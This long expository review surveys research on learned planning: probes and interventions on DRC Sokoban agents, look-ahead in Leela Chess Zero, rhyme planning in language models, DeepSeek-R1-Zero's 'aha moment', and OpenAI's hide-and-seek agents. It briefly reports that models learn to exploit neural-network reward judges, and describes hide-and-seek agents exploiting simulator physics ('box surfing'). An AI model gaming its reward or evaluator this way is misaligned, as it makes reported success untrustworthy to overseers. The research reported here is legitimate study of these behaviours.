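Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They used model-free reinforcement learning, which gives the agent no explicit way to predict what its moves will do. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory with the same layout as the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. In each round of computation, called a tick, the network updates each square's numbers using the board, their old values and the numbers of neighbouring squares. The version that later researchers studied most has three layers, runs three ticks before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

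In the later replications, the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. It also loses a small amount for each step. Unlike a pure outcome reward, this scheme rewards partial success, but it gives no points for looking ahead. It can even encourage short-sighted moves, because the agent immediately earns a point for filling the nearest target even when the box then blocks the way to another.

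The agent outperformed networks with structures designed for planning, and it handled new levels well after training on a small set. It also solved considerably more levels when the experimenters made it wait before its first move. Nothing on the board changed during the wait, so the gain must have come from extra computation. Guez and colleagues concluded that a model-free agent can show many of the behavioural signs of planning.

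This kind of behaviour suggests planning, but a network might benefit from waiting without forming any plan. Suppose it had learned the rule "don't block a corridor that has a box at its far end". Information spreads through the network's memory largely from square to square, so a signal about the distant box might need several ticks to reach the entrance. The agent would then do better after a pause, even though it had never worked out a route for any box. People who study animals have the same difficulty telling habitual from goal-directed control. The obvious next step was to look for a plan inside the network.

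### Finding a plan in the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a DRC agent for 250 million moves, after which it solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen. They proposed that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. This fits the definition of planning used here. The agent must predict consequences, but it doesn't need a separate model of the world to do so.

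To test the first condition, the researchers had to guess what form a plan would take. They proposed that it would consist of two facts about each square of the board. One is whether the agent will step onto the square again and, if so, in which direction it will be moving. The other is whether a box will leave the square and, if so, in which direction the agent will push it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so they let it finish each level and then labelled the earlier positions.

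The researchers trained probes to read these facts from the network's memory. The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. On the second layer, they scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four directions of a box push, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Probes that were given the board itself, including the eight neighbouring squares, scored only about 0.4. The network, rather than the probes, had therefore done most of the computation needed to predict where the boxes would go. If we draw the decoded directions as arrows on the board, they usually form routes from boxes to targets, though often with a wrong or missing arrow.

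The same method also showed that the agent's plan is more like a map with arrows on it than a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". Probes that looked for each of the agent's next ten actions, even though they could read a whole layer at once, did only a little better than probes that saw the board.

To test the second condition, Bush and colleagues watched how the arrows changed. In one level, the arrows first showed a box going down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent from reaching another box. Within a few ticks, they showed a longer route that worked. In other levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one of them to a different target. The arrows also adapted when the experimenters added or removed walls partway through a level, as expected if the network was planning.

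These are selected examples, and people can easily see deliberation in a moving picture. A more systematic test used levels in which a box stood next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns a point but blocks the corridor. With corridors 2 squares long, the agent solved at least half the levels without waiting. To solve that many, it needed two waiting steps with corridors 10 squares long and three with corridors 14 squares long. During the wait, the decoded arrows grew backwards from the far end, and the agent changed its first move once they reached the entrance. A simple warning signal spreading along the corridor would produce the same delays, but it wouldn't explain why the arrows formed a connected route.

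### Changing the plan

A probe may find information that a network holds but never uses, so testing the third condition requires an intervention. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short route or a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the shorter option. Each probe contains a pattern of 32 numbers for each of its five values, and adding a pattern to a square's memory makes the network represent that value there. At every step, the researchers added the pattern for "never" along the short route. They also added the pattern for one arrow at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had gone that way. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random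 patterns of about the same strength.

| Layer changed | Agent takes long path: probe's pattern | Agent takes long path: random pattern | Box takes long route: probe's pattern | Box takes long route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, presumably because almost any disturbance on the short route can turn the agent away from it, and their success varied widely from pattern to pattern. The third-layer result for boxes is the most convincing, because random patterns almost never worked there. The evidence is also stronger because these changes made the agent take a worse route, which a general improvement in its abilities would not have done.

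Interventions could also help the agent. It failed all of a further 200 corridor levels unless it had time to wait. Adding one or two suitable arrows to its memory let it solve many of them without waiting, as if the experimenters had supplied the part of the plan it would have worked out during the wait.

But hand-built levels with two clear options are a fairly easy test. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC agent and intervened at random points in difficult levels. When they changed the arrow for a box, the box moved in the new direction 49% of the time on average. The agent often did not make pushes that would have ruined the level. When they counted an intervention as successful if any of the three other directions worked without ruining the level, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the arrows for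 the agent's own path worked much less often, at 7% and 21% by the same two measures. The agent's behaviour therefore seems to depend mainly on a plan for the boxes, with its own path mostly following from that plan.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues could use the arrows to predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The plan was short and unreliable at the start of a level and improved over the first few steps, but the agent had to move before it was ready. In levels that the agent could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

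The agent had learned a partial solution in training. It sometimes walked in a small loop, returning to its starting point without touching a box, even though each step lowered its score by 0.1 points. Most of these loops began in the first five steps of a level. They also tended to occur when the plan was poor. The probe scored 51% at the start of a loop and 68% at comparable moments elsewhere. The probe's score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during loops and by 0.60 at other times.

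If the agent loops to gain time, giving it time should make the loops unnecessary. Six waiting steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with waiting steps of the same length, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in over 60% of levels. *Pacing Outside the Box*, an informal account of the work, reports that the network often finds the solution during the wait and then carries it out immediately. The researchers also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These agents stood still for many of the steps they would otherwise have spent walking in circles.

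Reward would favour this habit because a loop of four steps loses only 0.4 points, while finishing a level earns 10. If we ignore the other rewards, a loop increases expected reward when it raises the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points. Policy gradient training can reinforce the loops without identifying the benefit as thinking time, as long as loops early in hard levels are followed by higher reward than usual.

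### How the network builds a route

The probes showed that the network holds a plan, but not how it makes one. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the 2024 network's weights directly. Its three layers have 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected them all and classed 59 as path channels. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right when one is on that square. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

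Some of these channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel can store the second push until the agent has made the first.

To see how a route forms, suppose a box stands on open floor at row 1, column 1, and its target is at row 3, column 3. The weights that process the board raise the "down" and "right" channels at the box's square, marking two possible first moves. A box can enter the target from the left or from above, so the weights also raise "right" at row 3, column 2, and "down" at row 2, column 3, as possible last moves.

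The network then extends each piece one square at a time. The "down" at the box's square spreads to row 2, column 1, because a box pushed down from row 1 arrives there. The "right" that leads into the target spreads backwards to row 3, column 1, because a box pushed right from there arrives at column 2. These two pieces now form a route: two pushes down bring the box to row 3, column 1, and two pushes right take it to the target. Meanwhile, the other two pieces have joined into a route that goes right and then down.

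At the box's square, "down" and "right" are now both active, but the agent can't do both. The weights between them make each suppress the other, so a small lead quickly grows. In a level like this one, "down" won by the end of the second step because the weights by which it reinforced itself were slightly stronger. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights connecting the two channels, both routes stayed active.

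Walls make the network abandon routes by the same means. In one larger level, a route grew backwards from the target to a junction. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so the route went straight on, turned at a wall, and then ran into another wall. That wall produced a negative value, which the weights that had extended the route carried back along it. This weakened the route until the other branch at the junction, which led to the box, could take over. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this in 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was about to collapse. Making the neighbouring negative value positive saved that part of the plan in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values have other uses.

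The extension weights encode which square a box reaches after each push, which is part of a model of the game. So "model-free" describes only how the agent was trained.

### Does the network really evaluate its plans?

The two research groups initially disagreed about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues compared its planning to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once. Taufeeque and colleagues had suggested in 2024, with low confidence, that the network didn't search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no number in the network that represented a plan's value, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones on which a standard search program had to examine more positions.

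The later work on path channels explains much of this. Several routes exist at the same time and compete on how strongly and how soon they connect, but the network doesn't seem to calculate the total length of each. In one test, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each missing two squares. The agent chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter.

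In ordinary levels a short route usually connects first, so choosing the first route to connect gives much the same results as comparing lengths. But the training reward penalized every step, and the criterion the agent learned only approximates that penalty. The network passes the three-part test if evaluation can mean eliminating routes blocked by walls and taking the first good connection, but not if planning requires an explicit estimate of how good each outcome would be. The first reading seems reasonable to me only in the sense that matters for behaviour, which is that the agent rejects a route because of what would happen if it followed it.

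### Jump or slope?

To see when the ability appeared, Bush and colleagues saved copies of these agents after every million moves for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it could solve only when given five waiting steps. Copies with clearer arrows gained more from waiting, and both measures rose mostly early in training. The arrows then improved slightly over the remaining 200 million moves. This match in timing is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many things improve early in training.

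Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern in an agent they trained for much longer, 2 billion steps. Most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps. The benefit grew a little more until about 200 million, then held steady on hard levels and slowly declined on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had become better at judging when to take extra time.

One measurement does show a jump. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the weights that make competing directions suppress each other, using this score:

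(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

Here "self" is the average weight by which a direction reinforces itself, and "cross" the average weight between different directions. The score is +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however small they are, so values of 0.01 and −0.01 give the same score as the final values of about 0.5 and −0.2. The score rose from about −1 to +1 between 10 and 19 million steps, less than 1% of the way through training, which the researchers describe as a rapid phase transition. This jump shows when the weights took on the right signs, but their sizes kept growing long afterwards.

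### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is a harder game with a much stronger network to study, but it is a less pure test of learning from reward alone. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that combines a neural network with search. Researchers can switch off the search and study the moves the network chooses on its own. But the network was trained both to predict the results of games and to match the moves that search had favoured. Any look-ahead inside it might therefore come from imitating search, so finding it would not establish that training on wins and losses alone would have been enough.

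Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the network represents future moves. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, a simple probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Changing the activity on the squares involved in that later move had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of first move. They also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

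Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, extended the evidence of look-ahead to seven moves and found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position. This evidence is still less complete than that from Sokoban, where researchers can follow a route as it grows, fails and is replaced by another.

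A network that looks ahead also may not act on what it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, read off the move Leela's network favoured after each layer. Middle layers sometimes had the correct solution to a puzzle, and later layers replaced it with a safer-looking move. The network's general preferences about moves can apparently override a tactical solution. The third condition, that plans guide action, may therefore hold in some positions and fail in others.

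### Beyond the board

The DRC was trained only by reward, but the game and the network's design also helped it learn to plan. Sokoban is unusually well suited to the kind of planning it learned. The agent sees the whole board, every move has a predictable result, and each push affects only nearby squares. Boxes and targets mark where routes should begin and end. The network has a place in its memory for every square and updates neighbouring squares together over several ticks. Its designers didn't build in a search, but this structure makes a search over routes easy to learn.

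The process works on some boards larger than those used in training. The agent trained only on boards 10 squares wide, including the outer walls. After the part of the network that fixes the board size was replaced, the agent solved some larger levels with more boxes, but it failed on simple zigzag mazes 16 or more squares wide. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the values in the path channels faded as routes grew longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide and versions of another level up to 40 squares wide. Larger factors were less reliable because the plan could get stuck on a wrong route. The network had learned a procedure that works for longer routes, but its weights were only strong enough for the distances that training had rewarded.

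The same mechanisms appeared in four more DRC networks that started from different random weights, so the result was not particular to the first one. There is less evidence from other network designs and games. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a DRC playing a small version of Pac-Man, another game on a grid. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

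The methods may also be harder to use on other tasks. To find the arrows, researchers had to guess that the plan would consist of facts about squares, and they knew where in the network to look for each square. A network that learns to control a robot arm from the angles of its joints has no grid of squares to guide the search. If probes found no plan in it, the network might have none, or the researchers might have looked for the wrong thing.

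## Do language models plan, and what does reward add?

The Sokoban agents learned from reward alone, but a language model is trained on a large amount of human writing before its reward training begins. People plan much of what they write, so a model that can predict how a sentence ends will also predict the earlier words more accurately. Pretraining might therefore produce some planning by itself, and we need to know how much before we can attribute planning to reward.

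### Writing towards a rhyme

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The researchers gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

A model could do this by improvising, writing a sensible line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end, or by planning, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it. The researchers expected improvisation, but they found that patterns of activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line.

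They then changed those patterns. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The words before the ending changed too, from "like a starving", which sets up an animal, to "a powerful", which sets up "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a word's pattern made Haiku end the line with that word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan or their method misses some plans.

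This is less than the Sokoban agent did. Haiku represents at least two possible endings and writes towards one of them, but the experiment doesn't show that it works out whole lines and compares them. Researchers usually look for two simpler kinds of planning. In forward planning, something inside the model represents a later word and causes the model to produce it. In backward planning, the same representation also changes the words in between so that they lead up to that word. If a model uses the need to rhyme with "grab it" only when it reaches the end of the line, it isn't planning backward.

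### Do smaller models do it too?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reported both kinds of planning in 23 openly available models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). To move a model from one rhyme to another, they averaged its activity over 85 first lines for each rhyme and took the difference between the two averages. They added 1.5 times this difference to the model's activity at a single point near the end of a new first line, a technique called steering. Given a first line ending in "a bird's wing", one model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

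To test for backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. The model could no longer see what to rhyme with, but if the second line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should still produce that rhyme more often than chance. Every model did, and lines written under steering toward a new rhyme led to it about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one.

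Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, found the rhyming of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models much less impressive. They suppressed the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and amplified those for a new one. This switched the rhyme only in the larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and only about 40% of the time. Without intervention, the 14-billion-parameter model found a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time.

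The rewritten lines also did little to make the new rhyme more likely. While steering continued, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after its original line as after the rewritten one. With steering off, the model still produced the original rhyme after the rewritten line almost 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that these models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets.

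Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen-3 models, so the disagreement is not just about which models each group chose. The tests differ in two ways that probably explain much of it:

- Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so even a faint hint in the second could push the rhyme above chance. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in view, where its rhyme could easily outweigh a faint hint.
- Maar and colleagues used the whole average difference in activity and picked the layer and position where steering worked best. Hanna and Ameisen changed only features that a rule had identified as representing sounds, and they acknowledge that the rule missed many.

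The second study may therefore have found a low rate of switching because its intervention was weaker, and the first may have succeeded because its test was easier. Both results are compatible with a model whose choice of rhyme slightly affects the words before it.

Steering at the last word of the first line, the only place where it worked in all 23 models, has another problem. An improvising model must get its rhyme from that word, so changing the sound stored there will change its rhyme too. The line break is a better place to test because it contains no sound to copy.

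In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions by replacing a model's activity at one of them with its activity from a line with a different rhyme. At the line break, this redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Google's Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word throughout the line. Yet a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break in all three models, so, as in Sokoban, a probe can find information that the network doesn't use. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma one.

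The same model can also plan on one task and improvise on another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test for planning. Suppressing the representation of a later word must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. They gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Nothing in the network passed the test. The features for "habit" affected the output only when the model reached that word.

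But Gemma-2-2B did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs of items by the second item in each pair. Its solution put a comma after the name of the list so that it could add an instruction using the number 1 to pick out the second item (programmers count from 0). The model already represented the 1 when it chose the comma. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

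### Did these models need reward to plan?

Pretraining appears to be enough for this kind of planning. Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in base models too, having tested the base version of every model except Qwen3-32B, for which none was available. The effects were generally stronger in the instruction-tuned versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B could solve the programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version had solved by improvising, but did worse on those that involved planning. They concluded that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model already does.

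Hanna and Ameisen got a clearer comparison from simpler tasks. A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", but only because the next word is "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a". Performance rose smoothly with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80% of the time. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models often failed, but they already contained features for "accountant", and multiplying these by five made "an" much more likely. This kind of planning therefore seems to grow gradually with size.

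The base versions did slightly better than the finished ones on this task but much worse on another, which required repeating a short story about animals leaving and then choosing "is" or "are" according to how many remained. Some small models could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, and wrote sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

None of these comparisons isolates reward, because the training that turns a base model into a finished one also includes imitation. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the models of these sizes learned largely by imitating the outputs of larger Qwen models, which had received reward training. Anthropic's experiment tested only the finished Haiku, so it can't show which stage of training produced Haiku's rhyming.

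Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reward training might still create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In pretraining, the human text supplies the correct next word whatever the model predicted. A model that wrongly expects "are" is penalized for that one guess, then continues from a sentence that says "is". Their experiments did not test whether reward training has this effect.

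### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the "aha moment"

Reward has a more visible effect on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The most famous example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering, and gave correctness and format equal weight in the reward. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. DeepSeek did not use a neural network to judge the answers, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

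*DeepSeek-R1* argues that human worked solutions often omit the checking and reconsideration that a model needs to learn. DeepSeek left such solutions out of R1-Zero's training. After training, R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME with one attempt per problem, and 86.7% when the researchers took its most common answer from 16 attempts. During training, it also began to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, because the reward depended on the answer and not on the prose.

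DeepSeek's researchers illustrated the "aha moment" with a problem about the solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. An intermediate version of the model squared both sides twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and stopped. It wrote "wait" three times, announced an aha moment, and began again. DeepSeek presented this as evidence that a model can develop sophisticated strategies when given the right incentives. But the new attempt starts with the same step as the old one, and the printed example ends before the model reaches a solution, so it shows the model reconsidering but not finding a better plan.

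The main objection is that the base model could already do this before reward training. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. It sometimes wrote "Aha!" or stopped to check its work. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero produced such passages more often, but Liu and colleagues found that they did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

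This is less surprising given DeepSeek's account of its pretraining data. The data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add these answers deliberately, but acknowledges that the base model had seen a significant amount of written reasoning.

Liu and colleagues also questioned whether the growing length of R1-Zero's answers reflected deeper thought. GRPO, the method used to train R1-Zero, divides each answer's update by the answer's length. Suppose two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token answer, but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long mistakes less than short ones, and wrong answers tend to grow. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, and also stopped dividing by the group's standard deviation,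 wrong answers stopped getting longer and accuracy held up. The division by length may also explain some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, though extra length could also have helped it solve problems.

Traces of self-correction have been found even earlier. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) tested models at different points in pretraining by giving them reasoning that led to a wrong answer. When "Wait," was added to the end, a model could recognise and correct the mistake. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a small base model rarely reconsidered its work unprompted, but that its internal activity already differed between passages of self-reflection and other text.

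The evidence for DeepSeek's interpretation comes mostly from observing models during reward training. *SRPO* (2025) reports little checking or backtracking early in a run and a gradual increase later, and concludes that the model developed self-verification. But a rare behavior that becomes common looks much like a new one. If a base model reconsiders its work in one answer out of 200, someone reading a few dozen answers would probably miss it. A training step with 512 answers would include two or three such cases on average, so reward could strengthen the behavior whenever it helped.

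### Where "wait" comes from

A better test is to start with models that hardly ever use the word "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 cases in which researchers had applied reward training directly to such a base model. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Yet in 17 of the 18 cases, "wait" remained nearly absent, and none of the similar phrases they looked for, such as "hold on" or "let me check", replaced it.

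They also tracked how often the word appeared over the training of OLMo-3, whose developers have released copies of the model from each stage. The word was rare after ordinary pretraining. It became common during mid-training, a later stage of text prediction whose data included written reasoning, and even more common after reward training.

| Model and training | Accuracy before and after | Uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before and after |
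|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B: reward | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B: reward | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B: reward (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B: imitation of written reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B: mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B: reward, from its finished base model | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

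Some gains are misleadingly large. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model, for example, scored only 10.8% partly because the prompt format did not suit it. But the results make it hard to argue that reward generally creates this way of reconsidering, and they show that a model can improve a great deal without it.

Reward training did more than make OLMo-3 say "wait" more often. Kou and colleagues gave the model the first few steps of a correct solution, then gave it a copy with one arithmetic error. After reward training, the model was better at distinguishing the two, but it was also more likely to signal an error in general, including when there was none. Another form of reward training, starting from the same base model, did not make "wait" more frequent.

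R1-Zero fits this pattern. Its base model already reconsidered its work occasionally, and reward made it do so much more often. The sudden rise in its use of the word "wait" may reflect a real change in how often it reconsidered, but is poor evidence that the habit first appeared then.

### First the steps, then the strategy

Reward might still teach a model to choose better approaches, even if it learned the words for switching approaches in pretraining. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate choosing an approach from carrying it out. In a solution to an equation, "let's try a different approach" directs what comes next, while "3x = 12, so x = 4" carries out a step.

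To find such directions automatically, they collected short phrases from correct solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. Phrases about a particular calculation tend to occur in few solutions, whereas phrases that direct the reasoning recur across many problems. They therefore kept the most widespread groups, called the tokens in them planning tokens, and treated all other tokens as execution tokens.

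Eight language and vision-language models learned in two phases. At first, the models became more certain of their execution tokens, as expected if they were making fewer mistakes in calculation and procedure. Once this improvement slowed, their planning phrases became more varied, their accuracy rose, and their solutions grew longer. Models that already calculated reliably spent little or no time in the first phase.

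This order makes sense under an outcome reward. Suppose a good strategy requires ten steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will reach the right answer only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), so the strategy earns little reward. If each step becomes 98% reliable, the strategy succeeds about 82% of the time, and its advantage over a poor strategy is much easier to detect. Better execution can therefore help the model learn better planning, even if the reward stays the same.

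Wang, Xu and colleagues also modified GRPO to increase the advantage of planning tokens, so these were reinforced more after right answers and penalized less after wrong ones. Models trained this way outperformed those trained with ordinary GRPO, which suggests that the planning phrases themselves affect results.

But the method identifies planning by its wording, so it counts "let's try a different approach" as planning even if the model then repeats its old approach. DeepSeek's "aha moment" may be an example of this. To show that such a phrase controls what the model does next, an experimenter would have to replace it with a different direction and see whether the model follows the new one.

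### Planning as finding a path

It is hard to tell what reward adds in ordinary language models because nobody can list everything they learned in pretraining. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They reduced planning to finding a path through a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The model is given a start and a target and must write a sequence of points that follows the arrows from one to the other. This let them analyse mathematically what a simplified language model learns from examples and from reward.

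Suppose the arrows are A→B, B→C, C→D and E→C, and the training examples contain the paths A→B→C and E→C→D. Every arrow appears in at least one example, so the examples contain enough information to find the path A→B→C→D. But no example goes from A to D, and in the examples that end at D, the next point is always C or D. The model may therefore write A→C→D, although no arrow leads from A to C. It has learned which points tend to occur with a given target, and uses this instead of following the arrows. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that imitation can produce such spurious solutions, because it trains a model to match how often points occur together in the examples.

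In reward training, the model tries its own paths. A→C→D gets a reward of 0 because it uses an arrow that doesn't exist. If the model occasionally writes A→B→C→D, that path gets a reward of 1 and becomes more probable. When the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline, the policy gradient gives failed paths no weight and treats successful ones exactly like examples to imitate. The advantage over ordinary imitation comes from exploration, which adds correct paths missing from the original examples. As in the key game, exploration can't add a path that the model never tries.

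The same process reduces variety. Suppose a model chooses between two correct routes and a wrong one, with probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%. Its average reward is 0.8. If the policy has one adjustable number for each route, the average policy gradient update to that number is

probability of the route × (its reward − the average reward)

This gives +0.12 for the common correct route, +0.04 for the rare correct one, and −0.16 for the wrong one. The two correct routes are equally good, but the common one gains three times as much because the model tries it three times as often. The gap between them widens as training continues.

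Wang, Shen and colleagues showed that this loss of variety can continue after the model gets every answer right. Without a baseline, each successful attempt still makes its route more probable. A route that happens to come up more often is therefore reinforced more often, until the other has almost disappeared. GRPO would stop this drift, since all its advantages are zero when every answer in a group is right, but much of the variety may already have gone by then. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also preserves variety, though it can limit accuracy.

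Losing routes matters because a model that knows only one way to reach a target has no alternative when that way is blocked. It also gains less from making several attempts at the same problem. Wang, Shen and colleagues found that Q-learning, which learns a value for each possible next step, can keep several correct routes and learn from paths that another policy produced. But it needs a carefully designed reward, or the values it learns can be wrong.

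They found similar behaviour in Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, so the results are not confined to abstract graphs. But their simplified model chooses its next point using little more than its current position and the target. It is more like the noughts-and-crosses program with its table of positions than the Sokoban network, which extends possible routes and abandons those that hit a wall. If someone removed an arrow, the simplified model would need more training to learn the detour. Its success shows that exploration can teach a model which moves lead to a goal, even if the model doesn't weigh up the alternatives each time.

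## How does tool use arise when no reward mentions tools?

In the path-finding experiments of Wang, Shen and colleagues, the graph never changed, so a route that worked once would always work. When agents train against each other, a strategy can stop working because the opponent has learned to block it. OpenAI studied this in 2019 with simulated agents that played hide-and-seek, and the experiment is now the best-known example of tool use that nobody rewarded. The agents' networks started from random weights, so unlike a language model, they could not have learned about ramps from human writing.

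### The game and its reward

In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated physical world. Each game had two ramps, three to nine boxes, and randomly placed walls and rooms. An agent could move, turn, grab the closest object in front of it, and lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see other agents and objects only when they were in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone ahead of it.

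A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned any points, which gave the hiders time to prepare. In each remaining step, the hiders earned 1 point if they were all hidden and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. The only other rule was a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square, so touching a box or a ramp earned nothing.

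The researchers trained the agents with the policy gradient method PPO. One network controlled both teams, so each side always faced an opponent with about as much training as itself.

### Six strategies

At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders learned to run away. After about 25 million games, the hiders had begun to use the preparation time, before the seekers could move, to build a closed shelter by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only another 10 million games, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building anything.

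Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but by 380 million games the seekers had found another way in. They dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box, and rode the box to the shelter, which the researchers called box surfing. This worked because agents could move without touching the floor, and a box they were holding moved with them. In response, the hiders learned to lock unused boxes before building their shelter.

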